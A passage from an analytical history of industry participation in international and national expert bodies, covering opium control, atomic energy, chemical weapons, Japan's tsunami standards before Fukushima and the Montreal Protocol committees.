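The interested powers kept their committee, but the 1925 conference also created the Permanent Central Board to monitor the trade. Article 19 of the League of Nations' *International Opium Convention* (1925) called for eight people who "by their technical competence, impartiality and disinterestedness, will command general confidence". It barred them from holding "any office which puts them in a position of direct dependence on their Governments". The League's Council chose the members jointly with one representative each from the United States and Germany, which were not then in the League.

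Under the article, the Council had to consider including, in equitable proportion, members with knowledge of and connections to producing and manufacturing countries and members with the same ties to consuming countries. This gave the Board the producers' knowledge without giving producer governments a vote. *The Control of Narcotic Drugs and the Concept of International Administration* (1950) attributes the difference in membership between the Board and the Opium Advisory Committee to their functions. The Committee made policy, so it needed delegates who could speak for their governments, whereas the Board judged whether governments had complied.

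If a country seemed to be accumulating too much of a drug, the Board could ask it to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Board could recommend that other countries stop exporting to that country. These decisions needed a majority of the whole Board, or five of its eight members, even though four were enough to hold a meeting.

The Board depended on statistics from the governments it was monitoring. Its third session, which ended in October 1929, dealt mainly with the annual returns governments had to send. The Spectator's *The League of Nations* attributed the difficulty of designing a watertight form to gaps in the convention. The Board also had no right to question what a government bought for its own purposes, although this exemption did not cover drugs held for later sale.

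Article 19 protected members' independence from governments more clearly than their independence from companies. It did not mention commercial ties, so only its general requirement of "disinterestedness" could have ruled out a member who owned shares in a morphine factory. The Opium Advisory Committee did not welcome the new arrangement, and in 1927 one of its sub-committees argued that the Board was not an independent body.

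The sub-committee that planned the Board in 1925 expected to pay its members well, but the League paid only their expenses. Few people had both private means and no government job, as the Soviet Union and China complained after the Second World War. May describes how the United Nations then reinterpreted the rule so that serving officials could join the Board if they took leave from their government posts and accepted no instructions. This widened the choice of members, but an official who expects to return to a ministry still has a reason not to offend it.

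The 1931 convention added the Supervisory Body, four experts who examined countries' annual estimates. The Opium Advisory Committee, on which the drug powers sat, appointed only one of them. The Permanent Central Board appointed another and two international health bodies appointed the other two, so no single body controlled a majority. The experts could change a country's estimate only with its consent, but they could question it publicly and write an estimate for any country that sent none.

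The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which replaced most of the earlier treaties, merged these two bodies into today's International Narcotics Control Board. Article 9 of the convention repeats the words "impartiality and disinterestedness". It replaces the ban on dependence on governments with a ban on any position or activity that could impair members' impartiality, which is broad enough to cover work for a drug company. Three members must come from a list drawn up by the World Health Organization (Bewley-Taylor and Trace, 2006, *The International Narcotics Control Board*). The Board meets in closed session, so outsiders cannot easily judge how impartial its members are in practice.

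### Producers and manufacturers after 1945

Governments continued to set drug policy. In 1946 the United Nations replaced the Opium Advisory Committee with a Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 15 members were to include important producing and manufacturing countries. Later treaties on nuclear and chemical technology took the same approach. The Commission was not fully separate from the independent bodies, because its first chairman, Charles Sharman of Canada, also sat on the Supervisory Body.

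The Commission's biggest test was a plan to put the whole legal trade in raw opium under an international monopoly. The main growers had agreed on production shares in late 1949. In August 1950 the principal drug-manufacturing countries met in Geneva, first alone and then with the growers, and accepted the monopoly in principle. They also accepted international inspection, which governments rarely did at the time. Growers and manufacturers would each hold half the votes on the body running the monopoly. Within each group, some votes would be divided equally and the rest according to market share.

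Growers and manufacturers could not agree on the price of opium. Growers wanted to base it on the average for 1947 to 1949, while manufacturers wanted to start from pre-war prices and adjust for inflation. The manufacturers also asked the growers to promise not to export finished drugs, since a grower could obtain its opium more cheaply than they could. India, which had begun such exports during the war, refused.

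Sinha reports that drug companies feared higher prices under a monopoly, and that the American, Canadian, British, Dutch and French representatives then blocked the plan in the Commission. Most of those governments had taken part in the Geneva talks. The Commission turned to a treaty that put the burden on growers, the 1953 Opium Protocol. It limited opium production for export to seven named countries, but it took ten years to get enough ratifications, and the Single Convention replaced it soon afterwards.

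McAllister groups the states that negotiated the Single Convention by interest. Countries that grew opium, coca or cannabis wanted weak controls and wrote exceptions into the text. Manufacturing countries, including the United States, Britain, Switzerland and West Germany, wanted strict controls on crops and light ones on their own products. The other groups had little direct stake in the trade and differed mainly over how much power to give international bodies.

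The treaty rules on chemical derivatives show the manufacturers' influence especially well. The 1961 convention automatically covered most derivatives of the plant-based drugs it listed. Manufacturing countries dominated the 1971 convention on synthetic drugs such as amphetamines and barbiturates, which covered derivatives only if it named them. The drafting committee said it had run out of time to consider the issue. McAllister doesn't believe this, and infers that the manufacturing states had privately threatened to refuse any agreement that included derivatives.

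No document proves the threat, so the episode may not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of intent for capture. Still, it is hard to see a medical reason for treating derivatives in opposite ways. McAllister also devised his groups himself, and they don't fit every case. He places France outside the manufacturing group because its drug industry was weak and largely foreign-owned, but according to Knaffl-Lenz, France had been one of heroin's main defenders in 1931.

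### Could there have been control without them?

May, an American who served for many years on the Permanent Central Board, thought the interested governments had to be on the policy committee. He argued that independent experts might have proposed better rules, but governments would often have ignored them. Delegates from the countries that grew and made the drugs could go home and carry out what they had agreed. May also credited the system with a 57 per cent fall in reported heroin manufacture, from 1,347 kilograms in 1933 to 581 in 1947.

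The figure covers only what governments reported, and by the 1940s smugglers were relying increasingly on secret factories. May was also assessing a system he had helped to run. But the export limits support his argument, since they worked only because the main manufacturing countries observed them. *The Control of Narcotic Drugs* describes a country outside the treaties that both grew opium and made narcotics. When the Board asked for an explanation, the country agreed to stop manufacturing and to join the conventions. The Board would have had much less leverage if Germany, Switzerland or Japan had been free to replace any supplies it cut off.

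Opium smoking is the best evidence on the other side. The colonial powers promised in 1912 to suppress it gradually, but at a 1931 conference in Bangkok they were still unwilling to adopt effective controls. During the Second World War, when Japan had occupied most of the colonies concerned, the United States asked Britain, France and the Netherlands to prohibit smoking once they returned, and all three announced that they would. They may have changed their position because they were no longer collecting the opium revenue, or because they depended heavily on American help.

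May's argument is strongest for decisions that producers had to carry out, such as stopping shipments or closing factories, and much weaker for questions of fact. The League didn't need a drug exporter's consent to estimate the medical need for opium, or to ask doctors whether they could manage without heroin. The need for producers' cooperation also doesn't explain why countries that only consumed the drugs had to wait until 1930 for a fair number of seats.

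## Who sat on the bodies that governed nuclear and chemical technology?

The governments on the League's opium committee had an established trade to protect, but atomic energy had no civilian industry yet in January 1946. That month, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson chose five consultants to draft a plan for international control, and three of them were company executives.

*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946) lists the posts of the five members of the group that wrote it. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was vice president and technical director of Monsanto, and Harry Winne was vice president in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, and the fifth member was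 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They spent more than seven weeks working on almost nothing but the plan, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its introduction describes visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and days of talks with scientists, geologists and industrial experts.

Monsanto and General Electric had a financial interest in whatever followed. Time later listed both among the contractors of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme in 1947. General Electric ran the commission's Hanford plant and a laboratory in Schenectady. General Electric and one other company together held almost half of the commission's contracts with major firms, measured by value.

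The plan did not obviously serve them. It would have given an international authority control of uranium and thorium mines and of the plants that made material for bombs, leaving nations and private firms only the safer work, such as research with radioactive isotopes. A company that hoped to own such plants would have lost by this, but one that hoped to build or run them under contract might have lost very little, since an international authority would need contractors too.

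### Baruch's advisers

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch, a financier, had made a fortune as an investor before he left Wall Street in 1916 to advise the government, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bernard Baruch*. Among the associates he brought with him, John Hancock was a partner in the investment bank Lehman Brothers, Ferdinand Eberstadt ran his own investment bank, and Fred Searls was a mining engineer and Newmont Mining executive. Another associate, Herbert Bayard Swope, was a former newspaper editor with no comparable business tie.

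Searls's tie matters most, because the two plans differed over mines. The consultants wanted the international authority to own or lease them. Baruch's team disliked international ownership, and when Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, he asked only that the authority have "dominion" over supplies, with the form of control varying by deposit. A mining executive had an obvious reason to prefer this version. But uranium often occurs in ore mined for something else, such as gold, so an authority that owned every source would have run much of an unrelated industry. Bankers who distrusted public ownership on principle would probably have objected as well.

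Historians mostly attribute the plan's failure to two conditions that the Soviet Union rejected. Baruch insisted on punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States meant to keep its bombs until it was satisfied that controls worked. The business ties may have shaped the clause on mines, but they explain little about the dispute over these conditions. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, the ties show a motive but don't prove it had an effect.

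### The Atomic Energy Commission's two duties

The United States made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and controlling nuclear technology. The commission began with a government monopoly. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it safely. The commission had faced pressure to promote the industry even before that law. Time describes a report that criticized it for being slow to seek industry's involvement, and the commission's announcement that same week that the chemical company Du Pont would consider rejoining the programme.

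The two duties gave the commissioners a conflict of obligation, even if none of them owned shares in a reactor maker. A safety rule that delayed reactors fulfilled one duty at the expense of the other. Strict decisions were also embarrassing because the commission had itself forecast nuclear growth.

By the early 1970s critics in and outside Congress thought the Atomic Energy Commission was putting the promotion of nuclear power ahead of its regulation. They complained about its radiation limits, choice of reactor sites and handling of emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. In long hearings on cooling that began in 1972, some of the programme's own scientists doubted the commission's criteria. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later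 became part of the Department of Energy.

Conflicted regulation was not Congress's only reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, including coal and solar power. The split still left the companies other ways to influence regulation. Much of the regulatory staff moved straight to the new commission, which still relied on the companies for operating data, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the operators set up their own peer-review institute.

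### Reserved seats on two international bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both inspects nuclear material and promotes atomic energy. The IAEA's *Tsunami and Seiche Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations* (2025) reprints the agency's principal objective, which is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency's statute, approved in 1956, also reserves seats for the states with the largest stake in the technology.

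Under article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". It also designates the most advanced member from any of the eight world regions that has no member among the ten. In practice, 13 of the board's 35 members are designated, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Because the criterion includes the production of source materials, uranium producers can qualify as well as countries with reactors. Politics can also influence designation. South Africa held Africa's designated seat until 1977, when the board gave it to Egypt, though South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

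The board takes most decisions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so 13 designated states cannot block a decision that all the others support. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 of 35 votes are enough to block it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, makes a state's chemical industry an explicit ground for membership of its Executive Council. The council supervises the inspectorate and takes up suspected breaches. The convention's *Article VIII The Organization* gives the council 41 members and specifies how many of each regional group's seats should go, "as a rule", to the states with the most significant national chemical industry.

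| Regional group | Seats | Reserved for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The reservation is less strict than it looks in the table, because the groups must also consider other regional factors when they fill these 16 seats. Even so, the 16 states with large industries could together block a decision of substance. Such a decision needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so any 14 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining.

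The 16 industrial states on the council would have to agree before they could act together, and they come from five regions and include political rivals. The convention also reverses the usual default for its most intrusive measure, the challenge inspection. When one member demands such an inspection of another, it goes ahead under article IX unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even if all 16 industrial states voted together, they would be 15 votes short.

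Governments with industries to protect don't carry out the inspections. Inspectors and the Director-General may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and a Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who serve as individuals. The League similarly separated its opium committee from the Permanent Central Board. The separation here is also incomplete, because the council recommends the Director-General for appointment and approves the inspectorate's agreements on verification procedures.

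### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

Chemical companies had no vote in the negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they advised the governments that did. Their trade associations told negotiators in Geneva which chemicals had ordinary uses and how an inspector could check a working plant without learning its trade secrets. Some companies opened plants for trial inspections. In 1989 Australia brought governments and the industry together at a conference in Canberra, and the main American trade association later campaigned for the Senate to ratify the treaty.

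Unlike opium exporters, who earned their money from the use that the League was trying to end, chemical companies earned almost nothing from poison gas. They earned a great deal from products that shared ingredients with it. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. After Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, Western governments restricted exports of such ingredients, and suppliers risked public disgrace if a shipment was diverted to weapons production. A treaty with inspections gave companies a way to show that their plants were not making weapons. It also restricts trade with countries that have not joined, so exporters had a reason to want their own governments to join.

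So the industry had an interest in verification, but also in limiting it, because inspections cost money, interrupt production and may expose a process to competitors. Article VIII of the treaty reflects this concern. It requires the inspectorate to work in the "least intrusive manner" consistent with its task, to ask only for the information it needs and to protect what it learns. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants have to declare particular chemicals only above set amounts, and routine inspections then check the declarations. Even a company that sincerely supported the ban would want those thresholds to be high.

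### The committee that set Japan's tsunami method

Nuclear operators had a financial interest in how large a tsunami Japanese engineers decided a power station must withstand, because a higher wave meant building walls and altering plants that were already earning money. The government left much of this work to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional society whose tsunami subcommittee included employees of the companies that owned the plants.

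The subcommittee deliberated for about two years and published its assessment method in February 2002. According to JSCE (2016), the Japan Electric Association later based the tsunami chapter of its earthquake design guidelines on the method, and IAEA reports cited it. A private society's technical paper, which relied on research that power companies paid for, thus became the working standard.

Fukushima Daiichi's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), first designed the plant for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO later applied the new method, raised its pumps, made buildings watertight and lifted its defences to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. The committee's work therefore made the plant safer, but the tsunami of 11 March 2011 was more than twice as high as the raised defences.

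Newspapers and websites soon pointed to the subcommittee's membership. Kenji Sakata (2011), the society's president, responded in a statement on the report that May. He accepted that many members came from power companies, but said they took part as specialists in plant safety who could advise on the figures a designer needs. He complained that the critics had not discussed the report's content at all. He argued that it was an objective and systematic account of past tsunamis, wave sources and numerical calculation, so nobody's interests could have influenced it.

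Sakata's last claim is too strong, though he had a fair point about the critics. Somebody has to choose which wave sources to include, and old records don't settle the choice. After a government earthquake body warned that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, the society took up the warning in its next project, which was on probabilities. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the society had no wave-source model for the waters off Fukushima because it lacked data on past tsunamis there. Whether to treat a gap in the record as a reason for caution or a reason to wait is a judgement about safety.

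That later project openly depended on judgement. In February 2009 the subcommittee met at the power industry's own research institute and discussed a questionnaire on how much weight to give rival assumptions. JSCE's minutes of the meeting (2009) record a participant asking whether respondents who saw the previous results might have been swayed by them. The reply was that repeated rounds with feedback were normal in earthquake studies, and that a difference of 0.1 in a weight would rarely change the outcome much. The exchange looks like a competent technical discussion.

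TEPCO could also use the committee to delay new defences without influencing anything it wrote. In 2008 the company's engineers, following the government body's warning, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers then decided to ask the society to study the matter before they built new defences. International House of Japan (2026), in a review of the accident's lessons that draws on court records, attributes the postponement to TEPCO. The plant kept running in the meantime, and an unbiased committee would also have taken years to answer the request.

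On this evidence, membership gave the operators knowledge of the method, a role in developing it and a respectable reason to wait. The evidence doesn't show that utility members argued for a lower wave estimate, or that university engineers working alone would have produced a higher one. In the preface to *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), JSCE acknowledged both the criticism and its failure to estimate the 2011 tsunami.

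### What the parliamentary inquiry found about the regulator

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which was independent of the government and the operators. It interviewed 1,167 people and made more than 2,000 requests for documents. NAIIC's official report (2012) called the accident a man-made disaster. The commission criticised the industry's deep involvement in the tsunami method, but its main finding concerned the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which could have set stricter requirements than the method's.

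By 2006 the agency and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the site would cut off all power, and that one higher than the society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor core. The agency knew that TEPCO was putting off a response but gave it no clear instruction. It was equally tolerant of delay on earthquake safety. TEPCO had promised a final review of its plants against new guidelines by June 2009, but privately moved the date to January 2016.

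In 1993 a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power. NAIIC found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the operators to write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators required plants to prepare for a total loss of power, but the Japanese agency did not share the information. NAIIC thought the accident might have been avoided if the agency had shared what it could and required similar measures.

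According to the inquiry, TEPCO resisted new rules because it feared they might force existing reactors to shut down for alterations and might contradict what the company had told courts about safety. It worked against the rules through the operators' trade federation. The agency knew less than the companies and worried about lawsuits over plants it had already approved. It also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States in 1974.

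NAIIC concluded that regulator and regulated had changed places, and it used the English term "regulatory capture". One of its members, the law professor Shuya Nomura, cited Stigler by name. The case comes much nearer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than the opium or boiler cases do, because there are documented motives, lobbying over many years, and safety rules that the regulators weakened or postponed. This was corrosive capture, and almost none of it required a seat in the agency, where TEPCO had no vote.

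Yoshida, Matsuoka and colleagues (2017), in a Science Council of Japan review of how engineers had estimated tsunami heights before the accident, say that the official reports and the specialists still differ on some points. International House of Japan describes an earlier independent investigation that put more weight on the division of labour in which the government set nuclear policy and private firms carried it out. Under this arrangement, a company could always answer that it had kept to the government's standards, which is an even weaker defence when the industry has helped to write them.

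### Membership after the accident

NAIIC asked for a regulator independent of the operators, politicians and the ministries that promoted nuclear power. It wanted the new body to publish how it and its advisory committees made decisions, and to keep power companies and other interested parties out of that decision-making. It also wanted to bar officials who joined the regulator from returning to their old ministries.

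The engineers' society changed more slowly. JSCE's membership list (2012), in a file from that December, shows employees of at least seven power companies on the tsunami subcommittee, along with a director of the regulator's technical support agency. JSCE's *Activity Report of the Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee* (2025) shows that by December 2025 the 22 ordinary members included only four power-company employees and one researcher from the industry's institute. Most of the others came from universities and public research bodies.

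In 2025, at least ten of the secretaries worked for power companies, the industry's institute or a TEPCO engineering subsidiary, and others came from consultancies. The chief secretary came from the institute, as in 2012. If the secretaries prepare papers and drafts, as a committee's secretariat usually does, the industry keeps much of the power over the agenda that it would otherwise have lost by giving up ordinary seats.

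The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) now checks for conflicts. In the preliminary review of its tsunami research, officers counted members from the 11 companies that had commissioned the work, the industry's institute, and consultants and builders who might win contracts from the results. Together they made up no more than half of the membership, and the project passed. A limit of one half prevents these members from forming a majority, but it is generous for a committee that works by consensus.

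The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced the old agency in 2012, separates the roles more clearly. In October 2020, its earthquake and tsunami panel met to assess the authority's own research projects. The authority's minutes (2020) list three outside experts from universities and a public institute. They list one employee of Chubu Electric Power and two researchers from the industry's institute under a separate heading, "specialist engineers". One of those researchers had been chief secretary of the engineers' tsunami subcommittee in 2012.

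## Did industry experts help or hinder the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Its technical committees have always included people from the affected industries. Scholars credit several of these committees with speeding up the phase-out, but describe the one on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to sterilise soil, as bitterly divided. Because these committees all worked under the same treaty, comparing them is fairer than comparing the opium and nuclear power cases.

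### Who sits on the panels and who decides

The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. According to the UN Environment Programme's page *Assessment Panels*, the parties merged two of these panels after their 1990 meeting to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Its technical options committees each cover a group of chemicals or uses and study how users could manage without the chemicals.

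In the late 1980s, the organisers decided that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, describes their choices in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Most of the first experts worked for companies that used the chemicals, and others came from trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. The organisers at first excluded makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, because negotiators distrusted these companies after years of obstruction. Parson says this ban ended in 1990. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) describes a narrower ban, which kept CFC makers off the main panel but allowed them on the technical committees.

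The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets out the current rules. Governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. Each technical committee has about 20 members, including its co-chairs, who appoint the others after consulting the panel and the national governments concerned. Company employees can join any of these bodies, but serving government representatives cannot. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from their employers. They write reports by consensus, and the reports must reflect minority views.

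The experts estimate what is technically and economically feasible, but they are not allowed to recommend policy. Governments decide on cuts and exemptions. Industry members therefore have no vote on the rules, but they help write the advice that governments rely on.

### How industry members sped up the phase-out

Two American studies in 1979 estimated how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs at any price. The Rand Corporation put the limit at 25 per cent, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put it at 50 per cent. Parson thinks these figures were so low because supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims. The treaty's panel, which had that knowledge, repeatedly reported that users could cut use further and faster than people had believed. Its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Within 15 years the treaty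 had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent, and private reductions stayed ahead of the legal requirements.

Parson attributes the companies' help to self-interest. The 1987 treaty required CFC cuts of 50 per cent, so companies that depended on CFCs needed replacements quickly. The committees gave them a legal way to work on the problem with competitors, and brought together more expertise than even the largest firm had. Members also learned where they might sell new products and services. As well as giving advice, the solvents committee asked governments to encourage every maker of solid rocket motors to join an industry project to find, test and adopt substitutes, according to a UNEP report on exemptions for 1996 onwards.

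The organisers also chose members whose interests conflicted with one another. Companies that sold substitutes wanted a rapid change, while companies that would have to buy them feared the cost of moving too fast. Both understood the technology well enough to challenge exaggerated claims, which experts with opposing interests must be able to do in Krishna and Morgan's model.

According to Gareau, histories such as Andersen, Sarma and Sinclair's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2002) treat the committees as a primary force behind the phase-out. Stephen Andersen had co-chaired the panel and Madhava Sarma had run the treaty's secretariat, so the book is partly an account of their own work. The comparison with 1979 also has a weakness, because scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and governments had adopted binding cuts by the time the panel started work. Either change could have made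 companies more candid about what was possible.

### Halons

Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, destroy ozone more effectively than CFCs. The halon committee initially could not agree on a full phase-out because the substitutes were imperfect. It settled on a 60 per cent cut that users could achieve through greater efficiency. Yet industrialised countries ended halon production by 1993, before they stopped making CFCs.

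Halon users had large stocks and released only a small fraction of their halon on actual fires. By reducing unnecessary discharges and managing their stocks better, they could do without new halon long before chemical substitutes were fully available. Committee members helped spread these methods. One co-chair, Taylor, wrote the guide *Eliminating Dependency on Halons* for the UN Environment Programme.

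Halon use continued much longer than production, especially in aviation. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes a European proposal that would have let existing aircraft carry halons in their engine and cargo compartments until 2031.

### The methyl bromide committee

In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40 per cent of the world total. About half of the US amount went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. By 1995 UN assessors had calculated that eliminating methyl bromide by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other remaining measure.

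The methyl bromide committee had 65 members in 1994, including employees of the gas's manufacturers, which, according to Parson's history, had no plans to sell alternatives. In a passage Gareau quotes, Parson writes that manufacturers and many users fought to have the committee's report conclude that no alternatives existed, then attacked the report when it was released. The report was vague, but it instead put the uses without a viable alternative at less than 10 per cent of 1991 consumption.

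The members still disagreed widely in 1995. Most thought a 50 per cent cut was feasible by 2001, but a minority put the figure at either 100 per cent or only a few per cent. The main panel recommended a smaller committee and asked for an assessment of whether experts represented companies that sold alternatives. In 1997 the industry complained that the committee's latest estimate was too optimistic and reflected American political pressure. The committee replied, in front of the assembled governments, that the industry was protecting the status quo instead of trying to develop alternatives.

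| Year | Committee's assessment, as Gareau reports it | Governments' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Majority: 50% cut feasible by 2001 | Phase-out in stages, with an exemption for critical agricultural uses |
| 1997 | 75% cut feasible | Phase-out by 2005 in industrialised countries |
| 1998 | Alternatives for 95% of uses; no crop needs the gas | Request for another report in 2003 |
| 2003 | Alternatives viable for all strawberry and tomato uses | Large American exemptions for 2005 |

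The committee became more confident about alternatives even with manufacturers among its members. But its published conclusions hid the fact that members still disagreed. Gareau (2010) reports that some thought alternatives existed in virtually all areas, while others thought there were none for strawberries.

### How governments granted the exemptions

For CFCs, a government could obtain an exemption only if the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it was enough that losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption", as judged by the government requesting the exemption. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Methyl Bromide* explains that users apply to the American government, which reviews their applications and then asks the other parties to authorise the uses that qualify.

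In November 2003 the parties refused the first large American request. An American delegate warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported such treaties in the United States. According to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide in Montreal*, the other governments resisted larger exemptions again at a special session in March 2004. They gave way in November 2004. Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) puts the American exemption for 2005 at about 9,400 tonnes, or 37 per cent of 1991 use, and Gareau puts it at almost 10,000. The treaty had required a 70 per cent cut by 2003, so the United States could use more methyl bromide in 2005, when the phase-out was due, than in 2003.

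To justify its exemption requests, the American government cited trials at particular sites and market-disruption estimates by University of California researchers, whom the California Strawberry Commission helped to fund. Studies supported by the committee had found that a phase-out would benefit society overall. But American growers feared losing sales to competitors, especially in China, and the exemption rule allowed their government to put that concern first.

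Gareau concludes that industry interests dominated, but his evidence supports this more for the American government than for the committee. He reports that the committee found alternatives and that governments granted the exemptions anyway. The manufacturers' seats on the committee may still have mattered, because a divided committee was easier to dismiss. Gareau notes that both sides in the dispute used the committee's apparent lack of legitimacy against it.

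The exemptions then declined. A dozen nations agreed in July 2005 to reduce them by 20 per cent in 2006, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*. By 2007 the American exemption was just over 5,000 tonnes, and the next largest, the European Union's, was 700. The committee was still assessing new requests in 2024, in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*.

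These figures exclude treatments that keep pests out of traded goods, which the treaty exempts separately. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) reports that these treatments have consistently used about 10,000 tonnes a year for over 25 years, roughly as much as the American crop exemption at its peak.

### Did a stake in substitutes make the difference?

According to Parson's history, the panel's leaders met obstruction from the methyl bromide industry. They had expected the same kind of obstruction from CFC producers in 1989 but never experienced it once those producers joined. Both industries sent employees to the committees, so industry employment alone cannot explain the difference. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, pointed out that the methyl bromide industry made no alternatives, so it had no business interest in them.

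CFC makers had a large financial interest in alternatives. DuPont patented replacements in 1988, and Gareau reports that the new chemicals earned returns up to ten times those on CFCs. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, reports that a few transnational companies initially controlled the patents on making one important group of substitutes. Large producers could also afford the change more easily than small ones, and the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989.

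The timing complicates this explanation, because the CFC makers had little left to obstruct. DuPont had publicly proposed ending its CFC production by 2000 before CFC makers joined the panel, and by 1990 the largest producers were closing plants. The methyl bromide makers joined while governments were still arguing about whether and when to end production.

The prospect of regulation may therefore matter more than the availability of substitutes. DuPont and ICI, the main British producer, both stopped research on alternatives in 1981, although they were among the companies best placed to sell them. DuPont supported controls only when it believed they were coming. Parson similarly argues that the committees failed to attract serious participation when members thought they could block further controls. The treaty's offer of an exemption gave strawberry growers good reason to believe this.

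Cost is an alternative explanation. CFCs were often a small part of a much more valuable product, such as a refrigerator, so the manufacturer of the product could pay more for a substitute without raising its price much. A grower who used a less effective soil treatment risked losing part of a crop, and American negotiators argued that the results of such treatments depended on local conditions. The continued decline in exemptions suggests that many of these problems could be solved, though it doesn't show that they weren't real.

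The prospect of selling substitutes explains the halon phase-out least well, because countries stopped producing halons before the new chemicals were ready. Most of the early CFC experts worked for companies that bought CFCs, so they gained from having substitutes available whether or not their employers sold any. A stake in selling substitutes probably made producers more cooperative once they expected strict controls, but there is little sign that it would have been enough to secure their cooperation without those controls.

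Such a stake can also bias advice. Many early replacements for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which still destroyed ozone at 2 to 10 per cent of the rate of CFCs. In 1990 governments set a non-binding target of ending their use by 2040, and later moved the date to 2030. A company that had invested in these replacements had good reason to want a quick ban on CFCs but no restrictions on the replacements.

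### The conflict-of-interest rules of 2012

In 2012, the parties adopted new terms of reference and conflict-of-interest guidelines in *Decision XXIV/8*. They wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and noted that the UN climate panel and another chemicals treaty had already adopted conflict-of-interest procedures. The guidelines define a conflict as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs, or appears to impair, a member's objectivity, or that gives someone an unfair advantage. They also cover the interests of a member's partner and dependants.

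Members must disclose their jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and research funding every year, and report any material change within 30 days. The same rules apply to interests in a controlled chemical and in its alternatives, so many of the experts whom Parson praises would have had something to declare. A job in the industry does not disqualify anyone. Under the guidelines, members are expected to have different affiliations, with a balance between them.

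Removing a conflicted member from part of the work can be difficult. If consultation fails, the co-chairs of a technical committee can recuse an ordinary member, but recusing a member of the main panel requires the votes of three-quarters of the other members. On a panel of 20, that is 15 of 19 votes, so five members could block it. A member may also leave commercial secrets out of a declaration of interests, but must then take no part in any related discussions or decisions.

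The 2012 guidelines were still in use after the parties' 37th meeting. In the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, a co-chair declares that she has read them. The secretariat also publishes declarations in *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, where one of the committee's co-chairs describes herself as an independent consultant who has worked with users of the gas.

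### The new UN panel on chemicals

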